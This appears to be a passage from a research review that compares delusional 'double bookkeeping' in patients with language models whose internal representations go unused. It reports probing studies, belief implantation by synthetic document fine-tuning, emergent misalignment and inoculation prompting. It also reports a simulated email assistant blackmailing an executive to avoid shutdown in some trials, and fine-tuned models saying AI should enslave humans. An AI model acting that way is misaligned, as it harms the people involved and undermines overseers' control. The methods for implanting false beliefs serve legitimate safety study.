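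The researchers also trained probes to tell hazardous from benign cases using the model's internal activity. The best probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2 per cent, which means it had a 98.2 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Basu and colleagues subtracted 45 from 98 and concluded that a 53-point gap separates what the model knows from what it does.

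They then tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its processing through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The other three changed Qwen's internal activity directly. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting medical concepts (Steerling-8B) | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
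| Raising 20 hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing activity at layer 22 towards that of detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing activity at layer 23 towards that of detected hazards | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than switching off random ones, which corrected 26 missed hazards but lost 29 that the model had detected. The researchers had found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the features changed no answers. This would be expected if the model did not use the features, but Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The last two methods helped at high strength, but the better one still left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Both targeted the difference between detected and missed hazards, which only partly overlaps with the difference between hazardous and benign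 cases. Their limited success is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses its information about hazards.

The 53-point gap is not meaningful because it compares AUROC with sensitivity, which are on different scales. Sensitivity ignores benign cases, so a model that flagged every case as hazardous would score 100 per cent. AUROC takes benign cases into account and doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a case hazardous. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96 per cent of the 400 cases correctly, while the model's answers were right in 281 of them, or 70 per cent, a gap of 26 points.

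Some of those 26 points come from how the researchers scored the answers. A program counted a hazard as flagged only if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider" did not count. When Basu and colleagues refined the program, the model's sensitivity rose from 45 to 73 per cent. Thirty-seven of the hazards concerned privacy or whether patients were taking their prescriptions, and a sensible answer to those might not contain any of the listed phrases.

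The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, which include 132 of the 144 hazards. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of them were hazardous. A probe that learned only to tell the invented cases from the real ones, and classified every invented case as hazardous, would be right about 132 hazardous cases and 188 benign ones, which is 80 per cent of the total. It would be more accurate than the model's own answers without having learned to recognise hazards, and its AUROC would be about 83 per cent.

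The actual probe did better than that, making only about 15 mistakes, so it must have separated most of the hazardous invented cases from the benign ones. But those 15 mistakes could include all 12 of the hazards in real messages. A probe also reached an AUROC of 96 per cent at the first of the model's 28 layers, where the activity still largely reflects individual words. That probe may have detected only words that are common in hazardous cases, rather than a judgement that the patient is in danger.

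Even on the refined scoring, the model missed 39 hazards, and for some of these it may have had the information and failed to use it. To find out, one could train and test the probe on cases from a single source and compare its accuracy with the model's on the same cases.

### The same cases and the same scale

Two other studies avoid the problem of mismatched scales. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, used drawings from computer-aided design. They described the shapes in each drawing as text and numbers, and asked eight models which of eight relations held between two of the shapes, such as "parallel", "tangent" or no constraint. For each model, they tested a probe and the model's own answers on the same 2,000 pairs of shapes and scored both by macro-F1, which penalizes missed instances and false positives and weights all eight relations equally. A perfect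 score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.125.

The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B, which answered "coincident" 99.8 per cent of the time, scored lowest. Adjusting for each model's tendency to favour certain answers raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still far below the probes.

Liang and colleagues also ran a control that would have improved the hazard study. They trained probes on networks with the same architecture but random weights. These probes scored between 0.475 and 0.546, and training the networks added only about 0.2. More than two thirds of what a probe could decode was therefore available without training the network, because the numbers in the text determine the relation and even a random network preserves much of its input.

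The comparison was also unfair to the models in one respect. The probes had learned the task from thousands of labelled examples, whereas the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on 400 examples, their scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Liang and colleagues do not conclude that the models already had the knowledge and only needed to connect it to their answers, since fine-tuning can change the representations themselves. They did find that the models' internal activity was a better starting point than the raw numbers. With the same 400 examples, probes on that activity scored at least 0.611, while a standard classifier working from the numbers scored at most 0.484.

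In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) go further by locating where the information is lost and testing this with an intervention. They asked five systems to name the emotion in recorded speech, choosing from four options. Averaged over two collections of recordings, the systems answered correctly 47.4 per cent of the time, but a probe of their internal activity at the same point in processing was correct 75.2 per cent of the time.

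A model chooses an answer by scoring each option, so it may go wrong because its scores favour one option whatever the question, or because the information never reaches the scores. On one of the collections, the answers of a system called Phi-4-MM were 27.9 per cent accurate. The best rule that Peng and Nuchged could learn from the four scores reached 35.4 per cent, and a probe on the full internal state reached 72.2 per cent. So about 37 of the 44 points separating the answers from the probe came from information that was in the model's activity but not in its scores.

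The researchers then took pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same sentence with different emotions. They took patterns from the model's activity for one recording and used them to replace the corresponding patterns for the other. These patterns carried information about emotion but lay outside the answer scores. The model's answer usually changed little. Of these studies, this one comes closest to direct evidence for an inert representation, because the probe could use the patterns to identify emotion even in speakers it had not been trained on, yet changing them had little effect. However, the researchers changed only a few selected patterns, and the model may have carried the same information elsewhere.

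In all three studies the model was answering a question, so the studies compare what a probe can decode with what the model reports. A patient in the same position would be unable to say something that a brain scan could reveal. The man who bought the ice cream could say what he believed, so a comparison with him requires studying models that act.

### Putting a number on the belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole maze as text, reasoned in writing and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

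They define the belief-action gap as the expected value that an agent loses by not taking the action that its own estimated beliefs and values favour. Write q(s) for the estimated probability that the agent gives to state s, V(s, a) for the estimated value to it of taking action a in that state, and a\* for the action it takes. The gap R is:

R = maxₐ Σₛ q(s) V(s, a) − Σₛ q(s) V(s, a\*)

The first term is the expected value of the best single action, given what the agent believes. An agent can also lose value because it is unsure which state it is in, which is no failure to act on its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues measure that loss separately, as the value of knowing the state:

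I = Σₛ q(s) maxₐ V(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ q(s) V(s, a)

The sum of R and I is the agent's total expected regret.

Suppose the purchasing agent assigns a 0.8 probability to the factory having closed rather than stayed open. Ordering from the more expensive supplier is worth 10 if the factory has closed and 0 if it is open. These values are reversed for the cheaper supplier. The agent orders from the cheaper supplier.

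- Its order has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2.
- The best single action, ordering from the dearer supplier, has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- An agent that could find out the state before choosing would always get 10.

The total regret is 10 − 2 = 8. Of this, 8 − 2 = 6 is the belief-action gap, the amount the agent could have gained by acting on the information it already had. The other 10 − 8 = 2 is the value of knowing the factory's state.

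In the maze experiment, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs with probes and inferred its values from its moves. They measured everything twice, once when they forced the model to move without reasoning and once after it had reasoned.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

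The gap fell by 43 per cent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, even though the probes' estimates of those beliefs became less precise.

That loss of precision may itself explain part of the fall. If the probe in the purchasing example were less precise and put the chance of closure at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the agent would still order from the cheap supplier. But the total regret would fall from 8 to 6, the gap would fall from 6 to 2, and the value of knowing the state would rise from 2 to 4, which is the same pattern as in the table. In the maze, the model could read its position in the text at every step. Yet when the researchers tested the probe on combinations of position, key and door that were not in its training data, it identified the exact position 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after. At least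 some of the uncertainty was probably due to the probe rather than the model.

The estimated values are another weak point. They predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before it reasoned and 45 per cent afterwards, while random guessing among the four directions would predict 25 per cent. If the estimates are wrong, an agent that acts perfectly on its real beliefs and values will still appear to have a gap. As the estimates improve, the measured gap will shrink even if the agent becomes no more consistent.

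Inferring values from actions is also somewhat circular. If the purchasing agent always ordered from factories it thought had closed, someone using this method would tend to conclude that it likes failed orders, and would no longer see a gap between its beliefs and its actions. Psychiatrists face the same difficulty when a patient does not act on a delusion and they must decide whether the patient lacks the belief or the motive to act on it.

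The study has better evidence that the model left information unused. In a separate experiment with a maze of four rooms, the researchers used the same internal activity to fit two value estimates of the same kind, one to the best possible moves and one to the moves the model made. The first predicted the best move 96 per cent of the time, while the second predicted the model's move 45 per cent of the time. This suggests that the activity contained nearly all the information needed to choose the best moves.

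In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked it separately about the same position, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases look most like the man at the kiosk, because the model could report the information but did not act on it. The researchers picked these cases because the model had made an obvious mistake, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

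### Whether the model ever had the belief

A sceptic could say that the probes in all these studies detect something the model never believed. A model's activity can contain the information needed for an inference that the model has not made. A probe trained on the correct answers may compute the inference from that information, in which case the model had no belief that it failed to act on.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, take up this objection in a study of games. In the main experiment, a model repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent who played A with a fixed but hidden probability. The model saw the payoffs and the opponent's past choices. A probe estimated the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity, and the researchers worked out which action would be best if that estimate were right. For each of three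 open models, this action had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of 1,000 games.

The 95 per cent figure sounds worse than it is because the researchers compared a rule that always takes the better action with a model that chooses somewhat at random. Even a model that picks the better action nine times out of ten does worse than the rule. The size of the gap is more informative. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, got only 34 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play. Acting on the decoded estimate would have closed 96 per cent of the remaining gap.

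Part of the reason was a bias towards the label A. When the better action was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 per cent, but when it was called B the probability was much lower. Listing B before A did not change this.

To check whether the probe, rather than the model, was drawing the inference, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. For two harder quantities, including which of two types the opponent belonged to, this predictor did no better than chance, while the probe did well. So the model must have worked out something about those quantities. But the raw predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which can be estimated by counting past choices. The payoff comparison depends on that strategy, so the evidence that the model drew the inference is weakest for the quantity that matters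 most.

Their other argument doesn't depend on who draws the inference. The probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activity, and every component of the model begins by doing the same. Any information the probe can read is therefore also available to the model when it chooses. A richer representation, which the probe captures only in part, may govern the choice. That would explain why editing the decoded estimate had a weak effect, moving the models' play in the intended direction in about 70 per cent of the repeated games, where chance would give 50. But if the richer representation leaves out accurate and readily available information, the model is still failing to use that information.

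This seems right, but it shows only that useful information was available and that the models did not fully use it. That satisfies the informational part of the definition of an action-inert representation, but it doesn't show that the models believed anything. Patients assert their delusions with conviction, so what a model says is better evidence for a comparison with delusions than what a probe finds.

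Sobotka and colleagues found the same shortfall when they used the models' stated estimates. This test doesn't require access to a model's internal activity, so they could also run it on GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model. Acting on its stated estimates would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5 per cent of games with two actions and 28.1 per cent of games with three. The gap had almost closed for this more capable model in the two-action games, but it widened again when a third action was added.

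Stated estimates can also mislead, because asking a model a question can change what information is available to it. Okcu and colleagues point out that a model answers their questions about the maze in a separate run, so it may retrieve information that it did not use when it chose its move. Similarly, the neighbour's question about the drive to work would have reminded the man that Mill Street was closed.

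### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before acting can have the same effect on a model as the neighbour's question. The model writes down its conclusions, and that text becomes part of the input it uses to choose an action.

The maze experiments show how strongly this text can influence the choice. Okcu and colleagues paired the description of one position with reasoning the model had written about another, where it had made a different move. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from the position described. Adding a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct often switched the move, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the model had given its original move a probability of at least 95 per cent.

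Editing the model's internal activity during reasoning had far less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random pattern of the same size did. Replacing all the activity at the most responsive layer over the last dozen pieces of text redirected the move 20.8 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that other edits might work better, but the model's written reasoning controlled its moves much more reliably than the internal patterns they edited.

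The studies of games suggest the same thing. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably and their preference for the letter A weakened, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, showed little of the letter preference, and Claude's reasoning included explicit estimates of the opponent's strategy.

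Reasoning does not always connect information to action. The model had reasoned before it walked into the walls, and while reasoning it changed its preferred move many times. Most of these changes were not corrections to its view of the maze, since only 2.1 per cent coincided with a change in whether its reports about the maze were correct. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a worse one, all of its reports stayed correct.

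These results bear only loosely on the rival explanations of double bookkeeping. The task was the same whether or not the model reasoned, so a missing motive would not explain why its moves became more consistent with its information, to the extent that they did. Fragmentation explains this more easily, because writing out the position and the options brings together information that the model might otherwise use separately. Frankish's account also led us to expect that information would affect action more when the model reasons first. None of these studies changed one piece of information inside the model and compared the effect on its actions with and without reasoning, which would settle the question.

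For the purchasing agent, researchers would replace the pattern for "closed" with the pattern for "open" in both conditions. Suppose this raises orders from the factory by one percentage point when the agent orders immediately, and by 30 points when it first writes a paragraph about each supplier. The representation would be inert within a tolerance of 0.02 only when the agent didn't reason. A developer who had tested it without reasoning, and had relied on the result to keep the closure out of purchasing decisions, could cause a leak by letting the agent reason before it orders.

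## Whether an implanted belief stays where it is put

In the hazard, maze and game studies, researchers had to estimate what each model believed before they could test whether it acted on that belief. Implanting a belief removes much of that guesswork. Researchers choose a false claim, train a model to treat it as true, and check which of the model's answers and actions the claim affects. They can also compare the model with a copy without this training.

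An implanted claim competes with what the model has already learned. If researchers teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F, the new training does not erase what the model learned from the many recipes that give 350°F. The model may end up with both temperatures and use one or the other depending on the request.

### How researchers implant a claim

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means further training on generated texts that all presuppose the chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, normally one per copy of the model. They followed the same steps for each claim:

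1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and then wrote, criticized and revised thousands of them.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the head of each document and added an equal number of ordinary web pages.
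4. They trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, but not to predict the tag.

The variety of the documents matters. When the researchers used paraphrases of the description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less in related tasks.

The 24 claims had four levels of plausibility. The easiest to implant concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events that could have gone differently, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

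### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth by three measures, which the cake example illustrates. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. To test this, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The second is robustness, or whether the model holds to the claim when it is challenged. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third is whether the model's internal activity represents the claim the same way it represents ordinary knowledge.

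The researchers compared fine-tuning with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and kept the best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it, such as the link between cake baking and 350°F.

| Method | Uses the claim in related tasks | Keeps it under challenge | Standard probe reads it as true |
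|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly, but less for egregious claims | Often abandons it | Mostly, but not for the most egregious |
| Direct editing | Rarely | Rarely | Performs poorly |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly, but less for egregious claims | Mostly, but less for egregious claims | Mostly, but not for the most egregious |

A language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. A tested model that often gave ambiguous responses could therefore look more consistent than it was.

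Prompting and fine-tuning have similar effects until someone challenges the false claim. A model that has only read persuasive instructions still has the correct fact in its weights and returns to it under pressure. The fine-tuned models often defended their claims and tried to persuade the other model. Slocum and colleagues found that reasoning at greater length made little difference to another fine-tuned model, Qwen3-32B. It rarely abandoned the false claim partway through, and mostly reasoned from it instead of examining it.

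The standard probe had learned to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then searched for any single pattern in the model's activity that distinguished false from true, testing it each time on a claim they had left out. The test identified most of the false claims, but it missed all the claims implanted by fine-tuning about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected the unusually many words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

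The model that learned the inverse cube law was the least consistent about its claim. Under the real, inverse square law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational pull between them to a quarter. Under an inverse cube law, the pull would fall to an eighth, and a planet nudged out of a circular orbit would spiral into its star or away from it. The claim therefore conflicts with much else the model had learned. The model still used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers gave it a text that stated the law and asked what was false, it correctly identified the law.

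The gravity model may have found the false law partly because the request told it that the text contained an error. But models implanted with more plausible false claims received a similar request and usually failed to find the falsehood. The gravity model must have kept the correct law, or enough knowledge to recognize the false one, and used it when asked to look for errors.

This reverses the usual pattern of double bookkeeping. The man at the kiosk stated his delusion but acted on the ordinary view, whereas the model worked from the false law but gave the ordinary view when asked to check. The model is closer to the person Dutta describes, who acts as if someone were following them while sincerely denying it. A developer who asked the model to criticize a text about gravity would conclude that it hadn't adopted the false belief, and might then trust it to calculate an orbit.

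### A belief that depends on a tag

Fine-tuning puts a claim into the model's weights, where it is available in every conversation. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to create a belief that a researcher could switch on by writing it in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false claims, with each claim in a "facts" tag before its document. The model had to predict the document but not the tag, so it could learn to treat whatever was in the tag as true. The researchers then filled the tag with claims the model had never seen.

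They define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the claim without naming the prompt as its source anywhere, including in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about unseen claims, they report a rate of 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Their appendix gives only 0.54 after 100 claims for responses that don't cite the prompt, so the higher figures probably include some responses that do cite it. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the share of responses that acted on the claim without citing the prompt rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

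The belief was weaker under pushback. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model whether a claim was accurate, told it to reconsider, and then told it that authoritative sources contradicted the claim. In a test with 80 claims, the model still asserted them in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Models fine-tuned on a single claim kept asserting it more often.

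This kind of training also seems to work less well on larger models. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 per cent of claims after similar training, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. It was mostly following the tag as an instruction. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, by contrast, worked at least as well on larger models.

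To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity partway through the network into the words it points towards. They counted how many of the top ten words meant "false", "wrong" or something similar. Just after the original model read a false claim in the tag, the count averaged 0.53, compared with 0.007 for a true claim. For the trained model, the averages were 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones, so the lens showed almost no sign that the model treated them differently.

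However, training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so part of the fall may reflect a general weakening of the signal. The count also did not predict which claims the trained model would abandon under pushback. If it measured how firmly the model disbelieved a claim, we would expect the model to abandon claims with higher counts first.

When the researchers trained on documents alone, the model often believed the claims even with no tag in the prompt, at a rate of 0.56 in the mildest version of the training. They reduced this rate by adding ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers. These requests had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim. Even with these examples, faster training led the model to believe the claims without the tag.

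### Training against the measure

After this training, the model still sometimes attributed claims to "the provided facts". Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove the habit with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They rewarded responses that acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt.

Training a model not to mention the tag makes its belief rate harder to interpret. Suppose a model acts on the claim in 80 of 100 responses and cites the tag in 30 of those. The other 50 give it a belief rate of 0.5. Training then penalizes every mention of the tag, and the rate rises to 0.8. The model may now treat the claim as its own knowledge, or it may still be following the tag without mentioning it, so leaving out the tag is weaker evidence of belief than it was before this training.

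Earlier attempts show how easily the score can fail to measure what it was meant to. One version gave credit for responses that referred to the prompt indirectly. The belief score reached 0.95, but on direct questions, 78 to 93 per cent of the responses counted as belief cited the prompt. In another run, the model almost stopped reasoning and scored a perfect 1.0.

Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge the problem, and they ran their main tests on kinds of question that the reward didn't cover. The lens offers some further reassurance, because after reinforcement learning the model was more likely to abandon claims with a higher falsity count (a correlation of −0.37 between the count and holding the claim). Still, a clinician would face a similar problem with a patient who has learned that talking about a delusion delays discharge, since the patient's silence would then be weak evidence that the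 conviction had gone.

### What else the training changes

A model can bring up an implanted claim where it isn't wanted. One claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had produced strong trial results. When someone writing a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson asked a fine-tuned model how to make committee scenes moving, the model mentioned the drug's results. If every training document concerns one subject, a model can predict the documents better by becoming more likely to mention that subject in general. With a tag at the head of each document, the model can learn to associate this tendency with the tag. The tag and the ordinary web pages together greatly reduced such leaks but did not eliminate them.

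Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on documents describing an AI with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. They asked models whether various people, companies and places were real or fictional, and recorded the probability of the answer "real". Averaged over four such traits, that probability rose from 1 to 55 per cent for Harry Potter. The average gap in probability between real things and made-up ones unrelated to the documents fell from 87 percentage points to 31. Nutter and colleagues call this "reality drift". The models' preferences between pairs of options also became much less decisive.

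When they implanted false facts instead of traits, the gap fell less, from 87 to 67 points. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, reports that unrelated beliefs stayed largely stable in Llama-3 8B. The damage therefore probably depends on the model, the documents and the test.

Sutradhar and Roger used a similar test to compare their tagged model with 25 models that had each learned a single false claim. The scores below are the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

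| Model | Real things vs. famous fiction | Real things vs. newly invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned on one false claim | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Trained with the tag | 0.99 | 0.84 |

All the models still gave real things a high probability of being real. The loss came from invented things, to which the single-claim models gave an average probability of 34 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the tagged model and 1 per cent for the original.

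The tag may protect the model by making the documents' claims easier to predict from the prompt. A model trained on 10,000 documents that assert something untrue can predict them better if it becomes more credulous in general, but this helps less when the claim is already in the prompt. Nutter and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The average probability their models gave to made-up things fell from 59 to 28 per cent when even an uninformative tag was put before each document, although the models also showed the trained traits less. But Sutradhar and Roger's model was also trained on ordinary requests, which could account for some of the protection.

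Holding a false belief does not have to cause this damage. Nutter and colleagues trained one model on the documents before training it to act as an assistant. It accepted the entities in the documents as real, but its belief in other made-up things was only 5 points higher than in a comparison model. They got part of the same benefit with less compute by training the earlier version of a model on the documents and adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model.

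### When training spreads beyond its topic

The best-known case of training that spreads beyond its subject involved a way of behaving, not a factual claim. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and gave no warning. When the model was tested on other subjects, its answers sometimes included violent advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

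The same flawed code did not have this effect when users in the training examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the spread depends on the apparent intention behind the code. A request for flawed code explains why the assistant wrote it, so the model need not learn that the assistant is malicious.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea deliberately. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, then remove it when they use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour during training, the behaviour should mostly disappear without it. The AI company Anthropic has used a version of the method in training its own models.

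The misalignment mostly disappears without the instruction. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models in this way on bad medical, legal, financial, security and sports advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and 48.1 per cent of the time when the researchers restored the instruction. A request to be evil should produce some bad answers in any case, so prompts that do not ask for bad behaviour are a better test of the boundary.

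Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Conditional misalignment*. They also tried two other remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, and training on harmless examples afterwards. They then asked the models ordinary questions, and versions of those questions that shared some feature with the training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary question | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
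|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, of which the 20% with fish were poisonous | 0% (bored on a road trip) | 8.7% (bored on a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless conversation | Below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer laid out like code) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% (answer laid out like code) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% (question presented as class material) |

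Later training on harmless conversations removed all but a small part of the effect. The last row shows that Betley and colleagues' comparison case, which was meant to be harmless, had some harmful effect in GPT-4.1. It had almost no effect in GPT-4o.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to answer questions as Adolf Hitler would, and inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time with that instruction and never or almost never without it. Some also did so when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", and some even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only very similar instructions brought the persona back.

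Several changes keep the unwanted behaviour better confined. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own responses instead of another model's, the inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, down from 21.6, but similar and opposite prompts did not produce them. The same change did not reliably help Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. *Inoculation Adapters (2026)* reports substantially fewer leaks with a different method, which trains the unwanted behaviour into added weights that developers remove before use. *Don't Inoculate Everything (2026)* describes a variant of inoculation prompting that narrows the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back.

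O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental resemblances by inventing a word, which ordinary prompts should not resemble because it has no prior associations. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs behave badly only in a context with that name, then fine-tuned it on risky advice inside that context. Outside the context, misaligned answers on other topics fell from 41 to 17 per cent. But ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well overall, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Prompts related to the training data also still brought back the misaligned behaviour without the invented word.

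### Marked as false, idle or tied to a context

The comparison with delusion is an inference, since none of these researchers makes it. On Currie's account, a delusion fails to guide action because the mind treats it as something imagined. Two of Slocum and colleagues' experiments tested whether marking a claim as false has a similar effect in a model. In the first, they put a notice at the head of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model could recognize the notice when asked about it, but it still came to believe the more plausible claims. The notice weakened its belief only in the egregious ones. This result resembles the experiment in which distracted participants remembered false statements about an offender as true.

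In the second experiment, the researchers used conversations instead of documents. They told the model that the claim was false and that it must pretend it was true. When they removed this instruction after training, the model did not believe the claim. They suggest that training had changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. Consistent with this, the pattern that separated implanted claims from true ones partly overlapped with the model's response to hypothetical scenarios, which would be expected if the model treated those claims somewhat like suppositions.

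An instruction to pretend works much like an inoculation prompt, since both accompany the content in training and are then removed. If the model had stored the content as pretence, an instruction not to pretend should keep it out of the model's answers. But in Dubiński and colleagues' models, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the Hitler persona back. The instruction's resemblance to the training prompt mattered there, not what it told the models to do. Slocum and colleagues tested their model with no instruction, so their results don't show whether "Do not pretend" would have revived the false claim.

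A lack of motive explains less of the pattern, because the gravity model had as much reason to get the physics right when solving a problem as when criticizing a text. Similarly, a fishing trip gives a model no new reason to harm anyone.

Sutradhar and Roger's experiment with a simulated company bears more directly on motive. The larger tagged model played an email assistant that learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. With no stated goal, it blackmailed the executive in 11 of 60 trials. When the system prompt gave it the goal of putting business results before ethics, it did so in 23. When the same goal appeared in the tag as a fact about the assistant, it did so in 14. This fits the view that information alone does not provide a motive. But this model mostly treated the tag as an instruction rather than as its own knowledge, so it may not have believed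 what the tag said about its goal.

Dependence on context fits the results best. As an explanation of patients' beliefs, fragmentation was weak because it did not specify in advance which situations would call up which beliefs. Kwon and colleagues found a way to predict this for models. For each prompt, they measured how closely the model's activity just before it answered resembled its average activity on the inoculated training examples. Prompts with a closer resemblance tended to produce more misaligned answers, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in two models. Similarity of meaning between the prompts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the unwanted behaviour was writing in capital letters, the internal measure did even better and similarity of meaning did not predict the behaviour.

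These are correlations. To test whether the resemblance causes the behaviour, researchers would have to shift the model's activity towards the training context while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the behaviour returned, the boundary would depend on which situations the model treats as the same, and a person may group them differently. A developer who tries to confine belief in a fictional factory closure to planning exercises could then read every ordinary request, find none that resembled an exercise, and still miss one that leads the model to treat the closure as real.

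## Designs in which an agent acts as if a belief were false

Fine-tuning confines a belief or habit only roughly, and a prompt about a fishing trip can bring it out. A developer could instead try to design the agent's reward or way of planning so that the agent keeps an accurate belief but the belief is irrelevant to some of its choices. Most work on this idea is mathematical and concerns idealized agents that always choose the action with the highest expected value. Its guarantees are exact but hold only under stated conditions.

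### Indifference to an explosion

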